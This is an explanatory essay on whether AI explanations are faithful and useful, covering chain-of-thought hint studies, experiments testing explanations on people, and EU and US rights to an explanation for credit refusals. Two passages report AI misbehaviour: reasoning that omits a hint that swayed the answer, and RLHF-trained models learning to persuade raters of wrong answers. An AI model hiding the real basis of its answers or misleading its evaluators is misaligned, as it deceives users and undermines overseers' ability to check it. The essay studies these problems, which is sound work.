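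Quoting a single rate for how often models acknowledge hints makes little sense, because the rate varies between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of affected answers in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning for about a quarter of the affected answers didn't acknowledge the hint that had changed them.

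An applicant may not see the chain of thought. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for keywords, and found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A more mundane explanation is that the question asked them to select one option, so they had little reason to add anything. Under either explanation, a reader who sees only the final answer misses the mention of the hint.

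Evidence also suggests that models are set to use a hint before they write anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. A simple classifier that read the model's internal values before the first word of reasoning did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought.

### Omission or falsehood

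Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any short text about a network's processing must leave things out, but what remains may still be true. They ran a planted-hint test on three small models, found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed, and then put the failures through other tests.

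In one experiment, researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. So some of the chains of thought that failed the hint test did affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked the models the same questions many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other hints, extra tries made little difference. They take the rise as a sign that the models had been reasoning about the hint but often didn't mention it.

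This is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows. A model that mentions the hint at random in 10% of its answers has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries, but an applicant gets only one letter. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance in 16 tries is only 1.6%, which would look like a flat line.

Their best evidence comes from swapping texts between questions. In an invented example, the model gives the hinted answer a 10% probability when it sees the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question.

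- Add the hint but keep the old reasoning, and the probability rises to 30%. The direct effect of the hint is 20 points.
- Remove the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence, and the probability rises to 45%. The effect that passes through the text is 35 points.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found that it influenced all three models' choices through the reasoning text, even though the text never mentioned it. Such reasoning therefore does not always just justify a choice the model has already made.

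But text can influence a choice and still hide the reason for it. Suppose a manager privately tells a clerk to find against a loan applicant. The clerk writes a report that emphasizes a missed payment, and a committee reads it and refuses the loan. The report caused the refusal, and everything in it may be true, yet the applicant would have got the loan if the manager hadn't intervened. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest false. But if the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, the answer is the manager's instruction, which the report omits.

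### Problems too long to solve silently

Some chains of thought may have to be faithful because the model needs them to reach its answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it writes its next token. Two steps are well within the limit. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. A calculation with hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, would exceed the limit, so the model would have to write down intermediate results and read them back.

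Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their written steps when problems are harder for them. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model depended on the step, the error should carry through to the answer. This table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

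| Problems | Solved without interference | Wrong answer after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On grade-school math problems, the model nearly always continued as if the altered step weren't there. A reader who took those steps to be the reasons for the answer would have been mistaken.

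The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the math problems and statements in the others. When they also altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong, about 16 times the rate for grade-school math. An unreliable model might also fail after any change, whether or not it needed the altered step. But they found that the inserted words appeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that ignored the change.

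So the argument has some support, at least for small models. But Jia and Mu stress that they tested only whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation. The argument is also least useful for the choices people most want explained. A loan decision, for example, weighs a few dozen facts, probably in parallel rather than in a long sequence, and a network can do that without writing anything.

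### One process decides and another justifies

People have the same problem. In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit (2022) argues that it often makes sense to think of the mind as one process that reaches conclusions and another that justifies them. Refuting the justification then doesn't change the conclusion, because the conclusion never depended on it.

Kulveit's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. One part searches through possible continuations of the game, which a person can follow move by move. The other part is a neural network that rates how promising a position is, based on what it learned from a huge number of games. The rating is more important and harder to explain. One could easily modify AlphaGo to find and display a few continuations that agree with the rating. A viewer might well be convinced, but would have only a superficial idea of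 why the program rated the position as it did.

Winning continuations that a program selects to show are weak evidence that a position is good. Suppose the program can play out 1,000 continuations and shows three that it wins. Perhaps 700 of the 1,000 end in a win if the position is good, and 300 if it is bad. The program can find three wins either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is zero. If it picked three continuations at random and won them all, that would be evidence, because it is almost 13 times as likely from a good position as from a bad one.

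Kulveit also warns that demanding clear reasons has drawbacks. A Go master who played only the moves that are easiest to justify would play much worse. And someone who refutes a weak justification may then reject a sound judgment that never depended on it. Kulveit suggests instead admitting that the judgment comes from a black box, and describing the experience behind it and how often it has been right. A lender would then give a well-calibrated probability and describe the loans the model learned from. That would be honest, but it wouldn't tell the applicant what to change.

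The lender can test the reasons its model gives by rerunning the model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with human reasoners like Kulveit's.

### Training for better explanations

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with grade-school math problems. A small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model learned to play both a "helpful" role, writing correct solutions that the small model accepted, and a "sneaky" role, writing incorrect solutions that fooled it. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately.

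A model trained only for correct answers solved the problems more accurately than one also trained to make its solutions easy to check, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax, and it is close to the loss that Kulveit predicted for the Go master.

A model's written solution can be easy to check without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The carrying method proves that 36 plus 59 is 95, however the model got there, and for arithmetic that may be all anyone needs. But no proof shows that refusing a loan was correct, so the applicant needs to know what the decision was based on.

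Another approach computes the answer from the written reasoning. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program faithfully shows how the computer got the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Many questions also don't translate into a program.

A third possibility is to train models to describe their own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) first trained models to choose between things such as apartments or loans according to randomly generated weights for each attribute. The researchers knew these weights, so they could check whether the models reported them correctly. The models did so fairly well, and extra training on accurate reports improved their descriptions of other choices too. An accurate report of this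 kind comes close to what an applicant wants, but the method requires cases where someone already knows the true weights, and no one knows them for a model's ordinary decisions.

### What a model can put into words

Whether a model can explain its choices in words depends on how much of its processing it can report. Gurnee and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token the model can write, they measured which pattern of internal values makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 texts, to write that token now or later. They could then look at the model's internal values at any moment and list the words it was disposed to say.

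Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was high on the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby and changed nothing else, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

In another experiment, they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, which told it that someone might have planted a thought. They then wrote the start of the model's reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. In most trials of this kind, the model went on to name the planted concept. This counts against Sarkar's strongest claim, since the model was reporting something from its earlier processing. But the model needed that opening to do so, and when nothing was planted, it was most likely to say "elephant".

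Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern for a concept into a reportable part, built from these word patterns, and a remainder. The reportable part made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in only 5%. Variance measures how large a pattern is, not how much it matters to a decision, so the small share doesn't mean that 93% of a model's reasons are beyond words.

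In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the words it was disposed to output. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and "adjective" did appear among those words while it was reading. The model used the fact that an adjective had to follow in both cases, but that fact became available for report only when the question called for it. A lender's model might likewise use a fact about an applicant without that fact being available for report, and asking for reasons after the decision may be too late to make it available.

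Results may be easier to report than methods. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the words their tool found included "nine" and then "seven". A model could probably report such intermediate results, even if it has no more access to how it got from one to the next than Claude 3.5 Haiku had to its rough total of 92. Gurnee and colleagues call their tool approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it misses any concept that takes more than one token to write.

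In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a related measurement to check chains of thought. For each token of the reasoning, they describe in words what happens in the model's successive layers, and they train a classifier to recognize from these descriptions where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method also works on other datasets and kinds of model. Such a classifier has to learn from examples that someone has already labeled as faithful or unfaithful, so it can't be used to settle whether a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is false or merely incomplete.

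## Testing explanations on people

A lender that explains its refusals could ask applicants whether the explanation was clear and whether they trust it. Their ratings would show how compelling the explanation is, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. To measure comprehension, researchers give people a task and score the results.

| Task | What a loan officer would have to do |
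|---|---|
| Predict the model | Guess how it will rate the next applicant |
| Catch its mistakes | Notice that it has misjudged an unusual applicant |
| Decide with its help | Make better decisions than the officer or the model would alone |
| Do the job without it | Judge new applicants with the model switched off |

Reading a chart correctly, as the ten practitioners did with weights of evidence, is a weaker test, because it doesn't require people to use what the chart shows. People can also do well at one of these four tasks and badly at another.

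### When people can see the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model was always a weighted sum of features. Some participants saw a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

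In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

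One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 and the prediction was too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

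weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the complicated, hidden one. This time, seeing the model's weights didn't make them worse at correcting its predictions for unusual apartments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

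The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people. Half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but made no significant difference when they did. A lender might therefore help its loan officers more by flagging unusual files than by showing them the formula.

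The weights can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice it. They were experts with plenty of time, whereas the participants were members of the public doing a short online task. The study also tested only one kind of model in one domain.

Relying on ratings would have led to a different conclusion. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the hidden eight-feature version. Yet both groups' estimates were equally far from the model's predictions. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

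### Accepting good and bad advice

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these studies, the model alone did better than people with its help. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy on their own and about 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their score.

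Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, and some saw the model's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument written by one of the researchers for the LSAT questions.

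On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% and the model got 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence averaged 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted averaged 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The total combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

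A good confidence score is hard to improve on with an explanation. In each set of 50 reviews, the model was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident (28%) and on one of the other 25 (4%). A reader who knew this could be wary of the first group and worry less about the second. Highlighted words don't separate the answers this way, because even a negative review often contains a phrase that sounds positive.

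The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those questions, as intended, but that only helps if they can find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't rise significantly.

People still liked the explanations. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the model's help had been useful. Those who saw explanations written by a person, with both sides shown when the model was unsure, were more likely to agree than those who saw only the model's confidence.

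| Task | Confidence only | With these explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| LSAT questions | 45% | 63% |

If a lender surveyed its staff and got results like these, it would conclude that the explanations were working, even though they had not significantly improved decisions.

### Michie's criterion

While preparing their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who had seen the weights of the two-feature model began to give estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction. These participants had apparently learned the model's rule and were using it themselves.

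The computer scientist Donald Michie made this kind of learning the highest grade in a scale he proposed in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe the three grades:

- A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

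Most machine learning today is weak in this sense, even when it is accurate. The *ultra-strong* standard is demanding, but researchers can test for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends it as a central aim for AI systems that do science, because a fluent account of a discovery may not reflect how the system reached it.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the criterion as a subtraction:

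explanatory effect = C_ex − C

C is people's average accuracy on new cases after they study a set of examples on their own, and C_ex is their average accuracy after they study an explanation of what a machine learned from those examples. If trainee loan officers judge 60% of new applicants correctly after reading past files, and 72% after also reading the model's explanation, the explanation's effect (C_ex − C) is 12 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation made people less accurate.

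This test doesn't check whether the explanation is faithful. A child could learn to carry by reading Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59, and so get better at addition, even though Claude didn't add them that way.

### Rules that students could not find alone

Muggleton and colleagues tested the criterion on 43 cognitive science students with an invented chemistry problem. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". One item had to lead to another through two links, and each link could be one of two kinds, just as a grandparent is the mother or father of someone's mother or father. A program called Metagol learned the rule from examples and wrote it in Prolog, a logic-based programming language the students knew.

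About half of the students first tried to work out the rule from the same examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The others in that group then answered seven questions, studied Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The remaining students did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules.

| Group | Average before the rules | Average after the rules |
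|---|---|---|
| 21 students who tried to find the rule | 1.76 out of 7 | 5.24 out of 7 |
| 21 students who went straight to the rules | not tested | 4.33 out of 7 |

The first row shows a gain of 50 percentage points, but some of that might come from practice. A safer comparison, between students who had only studied the examples (25%) and those who had only seen the rules (62%), still shows a difference of 37 points. Muggleton and colleagues call this result the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

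The gain is large, but the conditions were favorable. The program had found a complete and correct rule that fit in four lines, and the readers had studied the language it was written in. This method could not teach people a forest's 250 pixel conditions.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that people understand a rule better when they recognize the idea behind it. The researchers gave 78 students definitions of family relations labeled only "p" and asked what p meant. For "ancestor", the 32 students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 3.08 for the 39 who named it wrongly. But the researchers point out that working through the questions may have helped some students find the name.

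Researchers also tested whether defining a useful intermediate idea helps people understand an explanation. Defining "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules, but defining "parent" first cuts this to three. The shorter version seemed to help only in the hardest condition, where the evidence was borderline (p = 0.09).

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations can harm as well as help. They used a game with nine territories on three islands, in which a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) but looks different. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effects, partly because many adults already played it well.

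A program learned the winning strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. They call two marks in a line with the third space empty a "pair". The strategy goes like this:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can't block both.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

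In the main comparison, 58 people were recruited online. Half saw explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were correct. The explanations made no difference to finding one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who saw them did better than people who didn't (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, people did worse after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think these people had learned only part of a long rule. Someone who remembers to make a pair but forgets what has to follow may do worse than if they had just looked at the board.

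"Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning" proposes that an explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window" to help. One condition is that applying the explanation must take less mental work than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move doesn't meet this condition, since anyone who knows the game already looks for a line to complete.

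Second, the rules must not be too complex. Ai and colleagues measure complexity by how many sets of rules of the same size someone could write:

number of possible rule sets = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic terms, and j is the maximum number of conditions a rule can have. In the game, m is 4, p is 2, and j is 2.

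| Number of rules | Possible rule sets | Where this size comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | The most that online participants could describe well |
| 4 | about 1 million | The most that a small group of students could describe well |
| 7 | about 34 billion | The full strategy for winning in three moves |

This is less precise than it looks. Each extra rule multiplies the number by 32, so in this game the second condition just limits the number of rules. The limits of two and four also come from what participants wrote in the same study, so a new trial is needed to test whether they predict harm. The evidence of harm comes from one game and 29 people who saw explanations, but it suggests that a longer explanation can make things worse.

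People often played well without being able to explain their moves. Nobody wrote a good explanation of a three-move win, although 48% to 74% of the moves they were trying to explain, depending on the group, were correct.

### Explanations written by language models

Turning logical rules into readable text takes an expert's time in every new domain, and a language model could do it automatically. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether people learn from the result. Their system worked as follows:

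1. A program learned rules for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit.
2. Two language models specialized in code described the rules in plain English.
3. A language model trained for reasoning combined the descriptions into one explanation.
4. Three language models scored the explanations.
5. The researchers checked the top quarter for errors and chose which to use.

They wanted to teach participants to choose the most informative test. If a circuit has eight parts that could be faulty, a test that narrows them down to four whatever the result gives 1 bit of information, the most possible. A test that separates one part from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. Participants scored higher for choosing more informative tests.

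Ai and colleagues analyzed results from 144 people. Forty learned from practice questions with feedback, 62 also saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by an expert instead. They then answered questions about circuits and two similar problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any of the problems (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

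The explanations may still have had an effect, because a test with groups this small would probably miss one of less than about half a standard deviation. The explanations also came from models released by early 2025, and those from later models may help people learn more. But there was no sign of a gain close to the 37 points from Metagol's rules.

The scores that models gave the explanations suggested a better result than the researchers got. The models rated the system's explanations above those that a single language model wrote directly from the rules. They even rated the system's explanations of the island game above the hand-made ones that had helped people find two-move wins. Some explanations with high scores made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

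Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, the expert's explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone, but the language models' explanations didn't. The expert's texts were short and stuck to the main rule, so the result fits the idea of a cognitive window. However, Ai and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they split a modest sample in several ways, which often produces differences by chance.

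Other research on explanations in words has not tested them on readers. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images and explain their answers in forms ranging from plain sentences to formal logic. A separate step used a language model to grade the explanations on nine criteria, including comprehensibility. Three researchers also graded 192 cases, and their grades correlated reasonably well with the language model's on six of the nine criteria. The language model's grades therefore match the researchers' opinions to some extent, but they don't show whether a reader could use the explanations to predict or correct anything. Requiring formal logic also seemed to lower the classifiers' accuracy, from 93.8% without explanations to 90.1%, a difference of about 15 images out of 416.

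Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, uses the explanation itself as the model. One language model writes rules in plain English, and another follows them to classify each case, so the rules a person reads are the ones the program uses. To check that the rules weren't getting harder to understand as language models improved, Baker measured how varied the rules' vocabulary was and found no significant change. But this measure can miss rules that are hard to understand, because a rule with thirty conditions can consist entirely of simple words. Baker leaves tests on people to future work.

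### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Examples, as well as rules, can teach people what a model has learned. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its knowledge is spread over the weights of a neural network, not written as rules. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from it, including some that may go beyond what people know. They chose positions that illustrate each concept and showed them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

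Four players is a very small sample. If each were equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would improve about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Practice makes improvement more likely than that. If 70% of grandmasters would improve just from working on similar positions, all four would improve 24% of the time. Michie's criterion also requires a comparison with people who study the examples without the machine's help, and four players are too few to split into two useful groups.

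If even one grandmaster really learns a new concept from AlphaZero, that is enough to show that a person can grasp it. But the study covers only concepts that the researchers managed to extract, and the learners were among the best chess players in the world. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, or how an ordinary player would do.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to give answers they would rate highly. This rewards any answer that convinces the raters, even if it is wrong.

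Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its explanations convince people of 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The danger is that training could raise these figures to 95% and 90% without making any more answers right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that convince people | 60% | 92.5% |
| Convincing answers that are right | 67% | 51% |

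Approval has risen sharply, but a convincing explanation is now hardly any evidence that the answer is right. Its likelihood ratio has dropped from 2 to about 1.06.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers. To find out whether the reward caused this, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to reading questions and for programs that passed every test. This training had fewer side effects, and the models' answers became more accurate.

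But people's approval of these more accurate answers rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training had not rewarded good explanations, so the model's explanations were mostly unconvincing and often left people unsure whether its answer was right.

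## What the law accepts as an explanation

When someone challenges a refusal, judges and regulators have to decide whether the person was given good enough reasons. The most important European Union ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), decided on 27 February 2025. The case arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

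### A refused phone contract

A mobile operator in Austria turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to this information when a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them.

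The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court and argued that it didn't have to tell her more, because its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that what it had told her was not enough. The agency sent nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied. CK then sued the city.

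The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert, who thought the agency had to give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it had told her. The information she had received showed very good credit, while the actual profile rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure the GDPR required.

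### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the word "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch word stresses that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish word that it is important. The English and German words can also suggest that it is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

The court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used, and the agency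 must provide it even if its calculations are complex.

"Actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, and "intelligible" requires a comprehensible one. A printout of a neural network's weights would not be comprehensible. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it may not have been faithful, since it didn't fit the result. The court held that if the actual profile differed from the equal-weighting result, the agency had to explain the difference.

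The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive reason. But the CJEU offered this as an example and left the decision to the Vienna court, so contrastive reasons may not always be enough.

The CJEU ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled this out because a country can't decide in advance a question that has to be weighed case by case.

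This may also be the only way to check some explanations. The expert wanted CK to see scores that belong to other people, so an authority or court would probably have to examine them for her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers anyone affected by a decision that an organization bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers all the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

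The organization that used the system has to explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a loan, the lender has to give this explanation, even if it bought the model from another company.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and public values, argued in a commentary that the article could still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. Its clearest addition is for decisions in which a person has the final say. If a loan officer looks at the model's 40% and refuses the loan, the decision isn't fully automated, but it is still based on the model's output.

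The gap may be narrow for loans. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a right to an explanation when the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing.

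Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the requirements for Annex III systems moving to 2 December 2027.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that makes a system high-risk. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), written while the change was still a proposal, officials said that Article 86 would have no practical effect until that rule applied. The final law has the same structure, so a rejected applicant probably can't use Article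 86 before 2 December 2027, though no court has ruled on this.

Under the amended Act, a system already on the market or in use before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Some public-sector and large-scale EU systems are exceptions with their own deadlines. Read literally, a private lender could keep using an old, unchanged model under these rules without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

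### American reasons for refusing credit

American law has a narrower rule, designed for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give them the specific, principal reasons for the decision, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to choose the reasons when a lender scores each factor, including picking the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average applicant. The lender that weighs evidence could do this with its own weights, where a higher number means a greater risk of default. The averages in this table treat its past borrowers as typical applicants.

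| Factor | Applicant's weight | Average weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record (missed a payment) | +1.39 | −0.17 | +1.56 |
| Debt (high) | +1.10 | −0.26 | +1.36 |
| Income (stable) | −0.69 | −0.26 | −0.43 |

The lender would give the missed payment and the high debt as its reasons. It could leave out the above-average income, the base rate and the 30% limit. The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. For instance, a lender can list "length of residence" in a notice without adding that the residence was too short.

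The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, has issued guidance on how this duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, lenders should therefore understand their models, including those from other companies, well enough to give clear and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) adds that lenders can't just pick the closest reason from the CFPB's sample forms if it isn't the real one.

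The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal doesn't change the act or Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable suggests that companies document how their policies comply with the law itself, and expects federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue. A lender could now argue more freely that its model is too complex to explain, but it would have trouble finding support in the text of the law.

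### Three explanations of one refusal

The lender could explain its refusal by showing how it weighed the evidence, by reporting that 310 of the 500 trees in a random forest voted to refuse, or by telling the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been low. No court has ruled on these explanations, so the table gives an analysis of whether the law would probably accept them.

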